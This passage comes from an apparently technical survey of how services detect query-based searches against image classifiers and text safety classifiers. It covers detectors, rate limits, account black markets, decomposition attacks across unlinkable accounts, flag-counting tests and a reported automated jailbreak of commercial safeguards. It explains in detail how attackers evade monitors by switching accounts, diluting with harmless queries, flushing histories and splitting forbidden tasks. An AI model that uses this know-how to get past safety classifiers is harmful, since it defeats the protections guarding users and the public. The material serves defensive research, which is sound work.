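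Random cropping makes the tailored attack less effective. The defender cuts a random region from each incoming image and enlarges it to full size, which removes some of the disguise. At the largest budget, this reduced the attack's success against AdvQDet from 75.5% to 49.0%. The attacker can adapt again by using 5,000 queries instead of 700 and making other changes to the attack, which raised first-run success against the combined defense at the 0.05 budget from 11% to 17%.

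AdvQDet also raised false alarms that its designers had not measured. Ali and colleagues found that it confused 91% of 30 speed limit signs with other kinds of signs at the looser of two similarity thresholds, and 32% at the stricter one. When AdvQDet matches a query to a stored image, it returns that image's label, so an honest customer may get the wrong speed limit.

The January 2026 block-flipping attack gave a similar result for Blacklight. Liu and colleagues adapted the attack to avoid near-duplicate queries, allowed 100 queries per image and counted any detection as a failure. Blacklight never detected the adapted attack, and its two variants succeeded on 41% and 43% of images. Blacklight detected six rival attacks in 95% to 100% of runs, and none succeeded on more than 5% of images, but these rivals were not adapted to Blacklight. Without the adaptation, Blacklight detected the new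 attack in about 77% of runs, though the attack still succeeded on 22% to 25% of images.

### What a fair test requires

QPA's and GWAD's resistance to OARS shows that they do not depend on a distance threshold that an attacker can measure. It provides little information about their own weaknesses, so the retests needed different attacks.

Ali and colleagues propose that every evaluation should measure false alarms, limit the largest change to any pixel, try several realistic budgets, allow repeated restarts, and include an attack designed to avoid the detector. Each requirement exposed something in their own tests that earlier ones had missed. The other results in this section suggest that evaluators should also include attacks that finish within about 20 queries, since QPA and the two-step detector need that many to react. They also suggest attacking every step of a multi-step detector,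 because the first step may withstand attacks while the second has never been tested against one.

The table shows whether the published tests of each detector meet three of these requirements. An unmodified attack does not count as adaptive, even if it succeeds.

| Detector | Adaptive attack by another team | Repeated restarts | False alarms on similar images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blacklight | yes | no | yes |
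| PIHA | yes | no | yes |
| GWAD | no | no | yes |
| QPA | yes | yes | yes |
| AdvQDet | yes | yes | yes |
| Two-step detector | no | no | yes |

No outside group has tested GWAD's version with the added filter either. QPA and AdvQDet have been tested most thoroughly, but only against an attacker who receives scores. Ali and colleagues leave the label-only version of their attack to later work, and Lee and colleagues consider label-only feedback the most realistic case.

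## Accounts, rate limits and the price of a search

In the 2026 retests, an attacker who had to wait for QPA's daily resets would have needed five days to beat it on more than half of the images. A detector that can eventually be beaten may still be useful if it makes the search slow or expensive enough to deter attackers. That depends on the last two premises of stateful defense, that the defender can tell which queries belong together and that detection burdens the attacker more than it burdens the defender and honest customers.

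### How long a rate limit delays a search

A common rate limit, the token bucket, gives each account up to b tokens. Each query uses one token, the service adds r new tokens a day until the bucket is full, and it refuses queries while the bucket is empty. An account that starts with a full bucket can therefore send at most b + rT queries in T days. The bucket size b allows short bursts, while r sets the long-run pace. An attacker who spreads a search of Q queries evenly over n accounts needs

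T = (Q/n − b) / r

days, or no time at all if each account's share fits in its bucket.

The OARS version of gradient estimation used roughly 1,500 queries to beat Blacklight on CIFAR-10. To make a search of that length take a year, a service would have to limit each user to about four queries a day (1,500 / 365 ≈ 4.1). With r = 4 and b = 5, one account takes 374 days. Splitting the search across 30 accounts cuts this to 11 days, because each sends only 50 queries, and 300 accounts finish at once, because each sends five. Under the same limit, an honest customer with a dozen photos would wait about two days to submit the last one.

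Real limits are much looser. Chen and colleagues report that Google's image-labeling service accepted 1,800 queries a minute from each user in 2019. *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs* (Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr, 2023) cites a limit of 2,400 posts a day on Twitter. The table shows how long one account would take, ignoring bursts, to finish some of the searches described earlier under these limits and under a limit of four queries a day.

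| Search | Queries | 1,800 a minute | 2,400 a day | 4 a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient estimation, labels only (2019) | 325,200 | 3 hours | 136 days | 223 years |
| Boundary walk (2019) | 14,720 | 8 minutes | 6 days | 10 years |
| Gradient estimation with OARS (2023) | 1,540 | 51 seconds | 15 hours | 1 year |
| Block flipping (2026) | 39 | 1 second | 23 minutes | 10 days |

Rate limits were a better defense when searches took hundreds of thousands of queries. Even the strictest limit in the table delays the block-flipping attack by only ten days. Tightening a limit slows attackers and heavy users by the same factor, but attackers can make up for it by opening more accounts.

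### How many accounts a search uses up

A stateful detector can close accounts based on the content of their queries rather than their speed. The 2019 detector needs 50 earlier queries for comparison, so it can close an account no earlier than the 51st query. If it always closes accounts that early, a search of Q queries uses up about Q/51 accounts. The table compares this estimate with the bans or accounts that Chen and colleagues counted in 2019 and Feng and colleagues counted in 2023, all on CIFAR-10.

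| Search | Queries | Queries ÷ 51 | Accounts counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019: gradient estimation, labels only | 325,200 | 6,376.5 | 6,377 |
| 2019: boundary walk | 14,720 | 288.6 | 288 |
| 2019: boundary walk, hardened classifier | 19,928 | 390.7 | 391 |
| 2019: surrogate model | 8,192 | 160.6 | 82 |
| 2023: HopSkipJump | 1,063 | 20.8 | 21 |
| 2023: QEBA | 948 | 18.6 | 19 |
| 2023: gradient estimation, scores | 861 | 16.9 | 18 |
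| 2023: boundary walk | 680 | 13.3 | 14 |
| 2023: SurFree | 146 | 2.9 | 3 |
| 2023: Square Attack | 67 | 1.3 | 2 |

The estimate fails only for the surrogate attack, which sends widely scattered variations of an image, trains a small copy of the classifier on the answers, and then looks for an adversarial example on the copy. Scattering the queries halved the number of bans, but the attack succeeded on only 14% of images.

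The 2023 searches used up far fewer accounts, partly because several of them had easier conditions. Square Attack and the 2023 version of gradient estimation received scores, and SurFree, Square Attack and the 2023 boundary walk counted any wrong label as a success. HopSkipJump and QEBA are more comparable to the 2019 searches because they also used only labels and aimed for a chosen category. They needed about 20 accounts, compared with 288 for the 2019 boundary walk, although the two studies measured distortion differently. The 2023 counts include one account and about 50 queries for the test, described earlier, of whether accounts share a history.

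An attack that finishes within 50 queries loses no accounts, and the block-flipping attack, with a median of 39 queries, would often lose none. A defender could compare each query with only ten neighbors, in which case SurFree would use up about 14 accounts instead of three. But Feng and colleagues conclude from the detector's original analysis that using fewer neighbors would sharply increase the false positive rate. Hardening the classifier also increases account losses. In the "hardened" row, a boundary walk against a network trained on adversarial examples used up about a third more accounts than the same attack on an ordinary network.

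### Waiting for the history to clear

An attacker with too few accounts can wait instead. Chen and colleagues considered an attacker who has one account and somehow knows in advance which queries will trigger a detection. They estimated what the search would take using their most effective attack, gradient estimation disguised by an auto-encoder, which triggers 97 detections.

If the service keeps each query for t hours, the attacker can pause before each detection until the old queries expire. A search with d detections then takes about d × t hours. With t = 100, that is 9,700 hours, or more than a year. Storing the history costs the defender little. A user who sent 1,800 queries a minute for 100 hours would send 10.8 million. At 512 bytes each, the encodings would take up 5.5 gigabytes, which cost at most 14 cents a month per user to store at 2019 prices.

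If the service instead keeps each user's last N queries, the attacker can push the old ones out by sending N random images before each detection. With N = 10,000, that takes 970,000 queries. At $1.50 per 1,000, the search costs about $1,500, compared to about $20 without a detector.

Both figures assume that opening another account costs more than waiting or flushing. Flushing the history once costs $15, so an attacker who can get a new account for less would switch accounts instead. An attacker with several accounts can also avoid detection by sending 50 queries from each and letting the histories expire. Ten accounts and a 100-hour history allow 500 safe queries every 100 hours, so the 14,720 queries of the 2019 boundary walk would take about four months. SurFree's 146 queries could be sent from three accounts without waiting.

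Switching accounts does not help against Blacklight because it keeps one query history for the whole service, so the attacker has to wait until the service clears that history. *Blacklight* tested an attacker who stops at the first refusal and resumes after the next daily reset. On CIFAR-10, the fastest of five attacks, HopSkipJump, needed 1,125 queries and 1,092 resets on average (about three years). The boundary walk needed 2,285 resets (more than six years), and label-only gradient estimation needed 65,837 (180 years).

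These figures amount to a rate limit of about one query a day, applied to each picture instead of each customer. It is stricter than the limit of four a day, yet a customer who sends varied pictures would hardly notice it. A service could slow attacks further by resetting its stored fingerprints less often. Based on the storage per query measured for Blacklight, a service with 10 million queries a day would need about 600 gigabytes to keep a month of fingerprints, and the fastest attack would take about 90 years. But with more fingerprints stored, each legitimate query would be more likely to match one, and a popular picture would stay blocked for a month.

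The three-year estimate applies only to an attacker who keeps sending near-duplicates. The OARS version of HopSkipJump beat Blacklight on CIFAR-10 in about 1,600 queries without waiting for a reset. The adapted block-flipping attack beat Blacklight on more than 40% of images within 100 queries.

### When some queries cost more than others

The calculations so far give every query the same price. On a service that filters content, the attacker pays more for some queries than for others. A flag is the filter's verdict that an input is disallowed, and it is separate from a collision, which depends on similarity to earlier queries. A platform that flags an upload may warn the user, restrict the account or close it. An upload that passes leads to nothing. Debenedetti and colleagues therefore propose measuring the cost of a search as

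cost = Q_total · c₀ + Q_flagged · c_flagged

where c₀ is the base cost of any query and c_flagged the additional cost of a flag.

They found that earlier attacks, designed to keep the total number of queries low, had many of those queries flagged. On an ImageNet classifier, they treated the original category as the forbidden one and measured the share of each attack's queries that received that label. It was 50% to 54% for HopSkipJump and two similar attacks, 84% for the Boundary Attack, and 74% for RayS, a query-efficient label-only search that flips the direction of change in blocks of pixels.

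Much of this is avoidable, because attacks often measure the distance to the boundary in some direction. In the two-pixel example, (60, 0) passes and (60, 40) does not, and the attacker wants to know how bright the second pixel can get before the input stops passing. The answer is 25, and there are three ways to find it.

- **Halving the interval** tries 20, 30, 25, 27 and 26. It takes five queries, and the service flags three of them.
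- **Climbing one step at a time** tries 1, 2, 3 and so on until the service flags 26. It takes 26 queries and raises one flag.
- **Climbing in two stages** tries 6, 12, 18, 24 and 30, then goes back to try 25 and 26. It takes seven queries and raises two flags.

Debenedetti and colleagues compare this to the puzzle of finding the highest floor from which a dropped egg survives, while breaking as few eggs as possible. By the cost formula, the two-stage climb is cheaper than halving once a flag costs more than twice as much as a query, and the single climb is cheaper than the two-stage one once a flag costs more than 19 times as much. Real attacks divide the interval more finely. With 1,000 steps, a single climb can take 1,000 queries, while a two-stage climb takes at most about 63.

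Some flagged queries are harder to avoid. HopSkipJump uses most of its queries to test whether small random changes cross the boundary, and about half of them do. To lower that share, the attacker would already need to know the shape of the boundary, which the queries are meant to reveal. Debenedetti and colleagues instead replaced these tests with a smaller number of distance measurements, each of which triggers only one flag. They prove that, under certain smoothness assumptions, the number of flags then grows more slowly by a factor of d², where d is the number of values in the image, though the reduction they measured was far smaller.

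The tests of the new attacks used the ImageNet network, a classifier that detects dogs and one that detects sexual content, with 500 images per test and at most 1,000 flagged queries per image. With a limit on the largest change to any pixel value, the modified RayS needed 103 to 181 flagged queries to reach a typical distortion of 8/255. That was 2.1 to 2.4 times fewer than the original needed, but the modified attack sent 2.1 to 3.4 times as many queries in total. A version with a two-stage climb had 1.8 times fewer flagged queries and 8% fewer unflagged ones.

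Avoiding flags took many more extra queries when distortion was measured by the total change to the image. The best modified attack, based on HopSkipJump, reduced flags by a factor of 1.5 to 1.8 but sent hundreds of times more queries. On ImageNet, the original attack needed about 1,750 queries and raised 953 flags, while the modified version needed about 1.1 million queries and raised about 610 flags. If a flag costs 1,000 times as much as a query, the original attack is cheaper by nearly half. If a flag costs 10,000 times as much, the modified attack is about a quarter cheaper.

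Debenedetti and colleagues estimate that the real ratio lies between these two values, based on published rules such as Meta's one-day posting restriction after seven violations and its allowance of 1,000 photos per album. Platforms reveal little about how they enforce such rules, so the ratio is an educated guess.

They also attacked a commercial detector of sexual images, using 200 pictures. To evade it with a visible distortion of 32/255, the original RayS sent 225 queries, and 172 were flagged. The modified version sent 311, and 79 were flagged. The service charges the same for every query and does not penalize users for flags, so the following account numbers are hypothetical. An attacker who abandoned each account after seven flags would need 25 accounts for the original attack and 12 for the modified one.

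Counting flags would stop these searches sooner than the 2019 detector could. At the rates measured on the commercial service, the original attack reaches its seventh flag after about nine queries and the modified one after about 28, while the detector needs 51 queries. The two defenses also complement each other, because climbing toward the boundary in small steps produces the long runs of near-duplicates that Blacklight detects. In the two-pixel example, the climb from 1 to 26 raises a single flag, but a detector with a similarity threshold of 5 would refuse nearly every step. Debenedetti and colleagues did not test their attacks against similarity detectors. An attacker facing both defenses would have to space the queries further apart and accept a less precise estimate of the boundary's location.

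### What an account costs in 2026

If attackers lose accounts to detection, the protection it gives depends on the price of accounts. Designers of detectors have long assumed that accounts are cheap, and reports from 2026 on access to large language models support this assumption. Access to these models is valuable to resell, so there is an active market for it. Accounts with an image classifier may be harder to find for sale, but attackers could open or steal them in the same ways.

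Some sellers create accounts in bulk. *How fraudulent AWS accounts feed a Claude distillation market* (Dekker, 2026) analyzes an openly available program that opens free Amazon developer accounts, which include some use of Anthropic's model Claude. The program forges the browser details that Amazon's checks for automated sign-ups expect, then puts all the accounts behind a single connection to get around per-account limits. Accounts of this type sell in Chinese-language channels at a fraction of Anthropic's price, and one seller offers Claude at 6% of that price.

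Others steal accounts. Chavanne (2026), in *Der Schwarzmarkt für KI-Zugänge floriert*, reports that the identity-management company Okta found thousands of working login tokens in one collection of data taken from 5,871 infected computers in 162 countries. A token proves that its owner has already logged in, so a thief who has one can skip the password and any second check. Google's threat researchers, cited by David (2026) in *LLMjacking*, found that some victims of stolen keys ran up more than $100,000 in charges in a day. Antipov (2026), in *Полмиллиона запросов за 8 часов*, describes a case in which thieves sent half a million requests in eight hours. That is about 1,040 a minute, which a limit of 1,800 a minute would have allowed, and the total is more than enough for the longest search in the tables above.

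Many buyers never open an account and instead use a relay, a service that passes their requests to the provider through accounts it controls. *An Inside Look at the Relay Market Powering Token Resellers and Fraud* (Lenhard, 2026) lists one package that offered $3,333 of Anthropic credit for 425 yuan, or about two cents per dollar of credit. The ten cheapest of the 49 relays Lenhard tracked gave typical discounts of 94% to 98%. *Who Are the Token Brokers?* (Lenhard, 2026) describes the sellers as brokers who buy unused credit from startups and resell access to it. *80,000 relay servers help users in China* (Markovic, 2026) describes relays that hide users' identities from American providers.

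If classifier queries sold at 95% off, flushing the 2019 detector's history for a whole search would cost about $73 instead of $1,455. Closing a stolen account may hurt its owner more than the attacker, because the owner loses access and may have to dispute the bill, while the attacker loses only the value of the stolen access.

Relays also make it harder to tell which queries belong to the same search, because one account may carry requests from hundreds of unrelated customers. A detector that keeps a separate history for each account would record one person's search mixed with other people's harmless queries. Similar mixing defeated GWAD before its designers added a filter. Banning the account would cut off all the relay's customers, but the operator could move them to another account.

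Providers can make accounts harder to open by requiring a phone number, a payment card or an identity document. This discourages mass sign-ups but does little against stolen sessions, whose owners have already passed the checks. It also turns away honest people who lack the documents or don't want to hand them over. Providers can instead look for links between accounts, such as a shared payment card or similar timing. Dekker suggests that the account-creating program can be detected by how it randomizes its forged browser details. Law enforcement is another option. Feldman (2026) argues in *Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence* that the US government already has the tools to pursue resellers.

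### When nothing links the accounts

*Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) examines how much a defender can achieve with query histories if the attacker has hidden every link between accounts. Decomposition attacks on language models differ from adversarial search but raise the same problem. The attacker splits a forbidden task into harmless-looking pieces, requests each piece from a different account, and combines the answers elsewhere. Honest customers also request the same pieces for ordinary reasons.

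The defender in their proofs is better informed than any real one. It sees every request so far, knows which piece each one would supply, knows every link between accounts that the service can observe, and has unlimited computing power. Its only limitation is that it cannot see who will combine the answers.

Suppose first that the attacker tries each piece once, and that nothing distinguishes the attacker's requests from honest ones for the same piece. A task has two pieces. Ten honest customers ask for the first and 20 for the second. The cheapest way to be sure of stopping the attack is to refuse everyone who wants the first piece, which denies ten honest customers. If the service can tolerate only one denial on average, it can do this a tenth of the time, and the attack succeeds 90% of the time. Sun and colleagues prove that no defender can do better. With B the number of honest requests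 the service is willing to refuse, and D the number it would have to refuse to stop every task, the lowest possible success rate is

1 − B/D

or zero if B is at least D.

If honest requests for a piece keep coming from the same accounts while the attacker always uses new ones, the service can block the attacker by refusing new accounts. In the paper's data, this rule stopped all single-attempt attacks while refusing 0.8% of the honest requests for those pieces. When honest customers also used new accounts, the service had to refuse 17.5% of their requests to stop every attack.

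Retries weaken the defense further. Suppose that attackers and honest customers both resend a refused request, up to R attempts in all. To stop the attacker, the service has to refuse all R attempts, and it must do the same to honest customers who want that piece. Let d be the share of honest customers who want a piece the service would block, and let λ be the probability that the block is in force. For every honest customer, the service then refuses λdR requests on average, out of a total of 1 + λd(R − 1). Setting the ratio of the two equal to β, the share of honest requests the service is willing to refuse, and solving for λ gives the attacker's success rate:

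1 − λ = 1 − β / (d · [R − (R − 1)β])

The result is zero if the formula gives a negative number. The table shows the lowest success rate a defender can achieve when it may refuse 1% of honest requests.

| Attempts per piece | d = 0.8% | d = 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 80% |
| 2 | 37% | 90% |
| 16 | 92% | 99% |

As R grows, the fraction shrinks toward zero and the attacker's success rate approaches one, however small d is. This is the paper's central result, but it depends on how the service counts its mistakes. Each honest customer who keeps retrying adds R refusals to the count. If the service instead counts each refused customer once, and f is the share of customers it refuses, the lowest success rate is 1 − f/d, whatever the number of retries. With d = 5% and f = 1%, that rate is 80% after one attempt and also after 16. The second formula suits an operator who thinks being refused 16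 times is about as bad for a customer as being refused once.

The second formula assumes the defender can refuse a piece consistently, however the attacker words the request, but a real detector may let some versions through. If the best version of a request passes with probability r on each independent attempt, the attacker gets the piece within R attempts with probability 1 − (1 − r)ᴿ. With r = 5% and a task of three pieces, the attack succeeds 87% of the time within 60 attempts per piece and 98% within 100. The attacker can also learn which version works best from the refusals alone. In a simulation, an attacker who did so succeeded in 99.4% of attempts in the typical case, compared with 47.2% for one who always used the same version. The service learns much less from a refusal, because it never finds out whether it stopped an attacker or an honest customer.

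Sun and colleagues tested nine defenses and a no-defense baseline on 91 programming tasks that language models refuse, along with 11,393 honest requests for the same pieces of code. A policy could refuse at most 1% of those honest requests and 0.5% of unrelated traffic. The best defense within these limits still let 97.6% of attacks succeed at the first attempt. On types of task the defenses had not seen before, at least 99% of attacks succeeded at the first attempt and all of them by the second.

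The value of linking accounts is clearest in a test of a policy that had exact information about which piece of an attack each request supplied. With one record for the whole service, the policy stopped every attack but refused 22% of honest requests. With a separate record for each group of linked accounts, it refused no requests and stopped no attacks, because the attacker used a new account for each piece. A reference policy that also had information about who would combine the answers stopped every attack and refused no honest requests.

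The benchmark is deliberately hard on the defender. Each piece had at least ten honest requests that the defender could not distinguish from the attacker's, and nobody knows how common such requests are in real traffic. With only one honest request for each of the attacker's, one policy within the limits held the attack success rate to 40% on the first attempt, but the rate rose to 84% within five attempts.

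How far the theorem applies to adversarial search also depends on honest traffic. An unmodified search sends near-duplicate queries, which a shared history can catch by their similarity, without any information about accounts. The theorem's conditions come closer to holding when the attacker makes successive queries look like different pictures, as in the tailored attack on QPA, or when thousands of people submit the same popular picture.

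The proofs also assume that new accounts and retries are free, that the defender can only allow or refuse each request, and that it sees only the requests and the accompanying account information. The result may not apply to a service that breaks one of these assumptions. Sun and colleagues suggest reliable links between identities, payment or reputation requirements, limits on retries, and control over how customers can use the answers. All of these also place some burden on honest customers.

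Charging for retries is the most direct way to raise the cost of an attack. If each attempt has a 5% chance of passing, an attacker needs 20 attempts on average for each piece, or 60 for a task of three pieces. If the service closes an account after every refusal, nearly every attempt needs a new account. The attack then costs about $60 when accounts cost $1 each, and about $3,000 when they cost $50. The account price in this estimate should be the lowest at which an attacker can get a working account, including a stolen one.

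## Detecting searches against text safety classifiers

Losing accounts deters an attacker only if the service recognizes the search, and nearly all the evidence that services can do this comes from work on images. An attacker looking for wording that gets past a guard model or a moderation endpoint runs the same kind of search. But the attacker has more freedom to change a text than an image, and the safety classifier flags every failed attempt.

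### Fingerprints for text

TextFooler, a standard attack on text classifiers, replaces words with synonyms to change a text's classification. According to Feng and colleagues, it first removes one word at a time and queries the classifier to see which words matter most, then tries synonyms for those words until the classification changes. For a 200-word film review, the first stage alone takes about 200 queries, each containing the review with one word missing. *Don't sweat the small stuff, classify the rest* (2022) treats this pattern as so easy for a website to recognize that a practical attacker would have to search on a private copy or imitation of the classifier, and it proposes a stateless defense for that case.

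To handle text, Blacklight replaces each word with its embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for words with similar uses, and joins the lists end to end. It then fingerprints the numbers as it does an image's pixels. The fingerprints are smaller because a sentence yields fewer numbers than an image. On IMDB film reviews, Blacklight detected TextFooler and two similar attacks at the second query. Its false positive rate was 0.49%, compared with less than 0.1% on images.

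Feng and colleagues repeated the TextFooler test on 100 reviews, using a classifier built on the language model BERT. The attack succeeded on all 100 without Blacklight and on none with it. *Proactive Detection of Query-based Adversarial Scenarios in NLP Systems* reports that Stateful Query Analysis, which searches the query history for suspiciously similar sequences of texts, detected more than 99.9% of searches by several existing attacks.

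These attacks are not designed to avoid detection, so Feng and colleagues also tried a text version of OARS. It measures the difference between two texts by their edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one into the other. The attacker uses refusals to find an edit distance that avoids collisions, then sends random variants at that distance, made by adding or removing words and spaces. The attack succeeded 78% of the time and changed 20% of the words on average.

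This result is weaker evidence against the detector than the image results are, because the attack would change about 40 words in a 200-word review, which a reader would notice, and removing a word such as "not" can reverse the review's meaning. Feng and colleagues call the experiment preliminary, but the attack relied on the same leak as the attacks on image detectors.

### The freedom to reword

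The 2020 draft of *Blacklight* argued that a search must produce near-duplicates because it has to end close to the original image. TextFooler has a similar restriction, since it is supposed to preserve the review's meaning and most of its words. Someone who wants a forbidden request to pass a filter has no original text to stay close to, so there is no perturbation budget and the argument does not apply. They can use any wording that keeps the meaning, at any length and with any surrounding text.

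Suppose a request has 24 words, each with three equally good options, which allows about 282 billion versions. If the attacker picks one at random for each query, two versions have the same word in a given position one time in three and match on a given five-word window one time in 243. Each version has 20 such windows, so two versions share none of them at least 92% of the time. Embeddings help the defender a little because synonyms have similar numbers, but a window keeps its hash only if every number in it stays in the same bucket.

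The defender could instead compare meanings, using an encoder trained to place paraphrases close together. This would link the attacker's versions, but it would also link honest customers' queries. Thousands of people may ask a chatbot how to get rid of a wasps' nest, each in their own words, so popular questions would cause the same trouble for a shared query store as popular pictures. A student may also rephrase one question several times before getting a useful answer.

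An attacker who rewords an entire text at once cannot tell which change affected the classifier's verdict, so small edits remain more informative. Similarity between queries is therefore still a useful sign of existing searches, but attackers have more ways to avoid it with text than with images.

### Counting flags

If a service returns only "flagged" or "allowed", the attacker has to draw some flags to learn anything. A query that has a probability q of being flagged gives the attacker at most

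H(q) = −q · log₂ q − (1 − q) · log₂(1 − q)

bits of information. This is 1 bit when q is 50%, 0.47 bits when it is 10%, and 0.08 bits when it is 1%. An attacker who holds the flagged share down to 1% therefore needs at least 12 times as many queries to learn the same amount. This agrees with what Debenedetti and colleagues found for images, where ordinary attacks had half or more of their queries flagged and avoiding flags took extra queries.

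Most customers rarely trigger a flag. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes the system that screens conversations with Claude models for dangerous content. In one month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the system refused 0.05% of harmless queries. An earlier version raised the refusal rate on harmless queries by 0.38 percentage points.

A service can use this difference in a sequential likelihood test, which updates the evidence about an account after every query. As a hypothetical example, suppose the classifier flags 0.1% of an ordinary account's queries and half of the queries in a search. For each account, the test tracks how many times more likely its record of flags would be if it were running a search than if it were ordinary. This ratio starts at 1. A flag multiplies it by 0.5/0.001, or 500, and an unflagged query multiplies it by 0.5/0.999, or about one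 half. The service raises an alarm when the ratio reaches one million. If an account's first two queries are flagged, the ratio reaches 250,000, and a third flag in a row brings it to 125 million, which triggers the alarm.

The threshold of one million limits false alarms to one ordinary account in a million. An ordinary account's average multiplier is 0.001 × 500 + 0.999 × 0.5005 = 1, so the ratio's average stays at 1 however many queries the account sends. Because the ratio is never negative and averages 1, it can reach a million in at most one case in a million. This limit covers the account's entire lifetime, while the false positive rates of similarity detectors apply to each query. If every ordinary account behaved as assumed, ten million of them would produce about ten false alarms at most.

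To estimate how quickly the test detects a search, divide the logarithm of the threshold by the average gain per query:

n ≈ ln(1,000,000) / [q · ln(q/p) + (1 − q) · ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))]

Here p is the share of an ordinary account's queries that the classifier flags, and q is the same share for a search. With p = 0.1% and q = 50%, the formula gives 13.8/2.76, or about 5 queries. The true average is closer to 6 because the third flag usually triggers the alarm.

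Some honest customers trigger far more flags than others. A toxicologist, a crime novelist or an online forum moderator may often write about things the classifier is meant to detect. Anthropic's average of 0.05% would be the same if 99% of customers never triggered a flag and the other 1% did so on 5% of their queries. Raising p to 5% protects these customers, but each flag then multiplies the ratio by only 10, so the test takes about 17 queries to detect a search. The table shows the estimate for other combinations.

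| Share of the account's queries flagged during a search | Ordinary rate 0.1% | Ordinary rate 1% | Ordinary rate 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 9 | 17 |
| 10% | 38 | 96 | 669 |
| 5% | 93 | 335 | never |

The lower rows matter because an attacker can dilute the search with harmless queries. Sending nine harmless queries for each real one reduces the flagged share from 50% to 5%. If ordinary accounts have 0.1% of their queries flagged, the test then takes about 93 queries. Only about nine of those belong to the search, so the attacker has gained little. But if the service allows a 5% flag rate to accommodate honest customers, the same dilution hides the search completely. The service could reserve the higher allowance for customers whose work explains the flags, but attackers could try to obtain it too.

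An attacker can also delay detection by sending harmless queries before the search. Twenty of them reduce the ratio to about one millionth, and later flags must first reverse that drop. A variant called CUSUM (cumulative sum) prevents this by never letting the ratio fall below 1. Its guarantee is weaker because it allows an average of at most one false alarm per million ordinary queries, instead of one per million accounts. A service with ten million queries a day could therefore average up to ten false alarms a day.

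Both versions assume that an honest customer's flags are independent, but often they aren't. People who get a refusal tend to rephrase the question and try again. Three flagged attempts at one innocent question would trigger the alarm at the 0.1% setting, and six in a row would trigger it at the 5% setting. The service could count several rewordings of a question as one flag, but a search consists largely of rewordings, so this would also make searches harder to detect.

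An attacker can also avoid detection by switching accounts. At the 0.1% setting, two flags never trigger an alarm, so an attacker can abandon each account after its second flag. If 50% of the queries are flagged, each account lasts about four queries, and a search as short as the block-flipping attack on images would need about ten accounts. At the 5% setting, an account can draw five flags without triggering an alarm, so the same search would need about four accounts.

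### A successful search that drew many flags

*Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, a paper from the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), describes an automated search by Davies and colleagues whose only feedback was whether each query was flagged. The paper reports that the search needed about 660,000 queries to get past Anthropic's safeguards in February 2026 and about 800,000 to get past OpenAI's. The search drew so many flags that Davies and colleagues recommend batch-level monitoring.

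The search ran on accounts exempt from bans and other enforcement. UK AISI notes that repeated flags would probably have gotten a standard account banned, and cites such bans as an example of the monitoring it recommends. The experiment therefore tested how well the classifiers resist a search, but not whether account enforcement would have stopped it.

A rough calculation suggests that enforcement would have made the search against Anthropic's classifiers much more expensive. If only one query in 100 had been flagged, the search would have raised 6,600 flags, and an attacker who abandoned each account after two flags would have needed 3,300 accounts. At $1 each, the accounts would have cost ten times as much as the queries, which cost about $330. If half of the queries had been flagged, the attacker would have needed 165,000 accounts. But these figures depend on this search's high query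 count, and later attacks may need far fewer queries, as happened with image attacks, where the number fell from millions to dozens.

Monitoring across accounts is harder than counting one account's flags. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) discusses attackers who train a rival model on a commercial model's answers. It concludes from published reports that existing batch-level defenses probably detect such attacks only afterward, partly because the attackers use many accounts in different locations. It still considers real-time versions an important goal, since they could protect against many kinds of attack, including searches for jailbreaks.

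Late detection matters less when the attacker wants to reuse the result of the search. An attacker who needs a single misclassified image has finished once they find it, but a wording that gets many different forbidden requests past a filter is useful only while it works. A service that discovers the search a day later can still block the wording or retrain the classifier. After UK AISI shared its results, both companies developed defenses against this specific attack.

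The service can also look for similarity among flagged queries only. Suppose it receives ten million ordinary queries a day and flags 0.1% of them. Comparing the 10,000 flagged queries with one another is a small enough task for slower and more accurate methods than Blacklight's fingerprints. If a similarity detector wrongly matched 0.1% of them, it would raise about ten false alarms a day, instead of the 10,000 it would raise by checking every query at the same error rate. This estimate is optimistic, because flagged queries may resemble one another more often than other queries do. Jailbreak prompts circulate on public forums, and many people copy them word for word. The service might want to detect this copying too, but it isn't evidence of a search.

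The two-stage design that Anthropic describes could add another signal. A first classifier that uses little compute screens every exchange and sends suspicious ones to a stronger classifier, which decides whether to refuse. A monitor could count these escalations as well as the refusals. Attackers would have no direct way of knowing how many escalations they had caused, because customers do not get a refusal when the second classifier clears an exchange.

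### Requests that never draw a flag

Flag counting fails against decomposition attacks because the classifier correctly allows each request. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi et al., 2025) gives the example of people who used language models to apply for remote jobs under false identities. They asked for help with cover letters and interview answers, as honest applicants often do.

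The attacker here wants the answers themselves, not an input that the classifier gets wrong. A refusal is therefore a loss to them, and they have no need to explore where the verdict changes. Their requests may concern different parts of a task and look nothing like one another. Fingerprints and flag counts would then provide little evidence. The classifier would flag the attacker's queries as rarely as anyone else's, so p and q would be equal in the sequential test. Each query would contribute zero evidence on average, and the estimated number of queries needed would be infinite.

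Brown and colleagues built a test for this problem, Benchmarks for Stateful Defenses. The questions had to be harmful enough for well-guarded models to refuse and too difficult for weaker, unguarded models to answer, so that an attacker would have a reason to split them into small pieces and ask a strong model about each one. They used a model to write 4,800 candidate questions on dangerous topics in biology. Of these, they kept the 4,042 on which several strong models agreed on the answer, then the 1,227 of those that a safety-trained model refused, and finally the 50 that weak models usually got wrong.

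When Brown and colleagues put the questions directly to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it answered 3.0% correctly, mostly because it refused. The success rate rose to 41.6% when a weak model broke each question into harmless-looking parts and assembled the replies. The same method raised the success rate for GPT-5 from 1.3% to 45.3%.

They then measured how well monitors could recognize the parts. The harmful examples came from the refused questions, and the harmless ones from questions on related subjects that models answer freely. They report AUC, the probability that a monitor scores a random harmful example above a random harmless one, so chance is 0.5. Llama Guard 3, an open-weight guard model, scored 0.60 on the parts and 0.71 on ordinary jailbreak prompts. After training on examples of the same attacks, it scored 0.76 on the parts and 0.89 on the jailbreak prompts.

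Brown and colleagues first considered a stateful monitor that gives a classifier the user's most recent prompts, up to about 100. An attacker can defeat this by sending enough harmless prompts to push the suspicious ones out. Their alternative keeps the 30 prompts with the highest individual suspicion scores, however old they are, and has a classifier judge the user from those. They simulated users with 10 to 400 earlier prompts.

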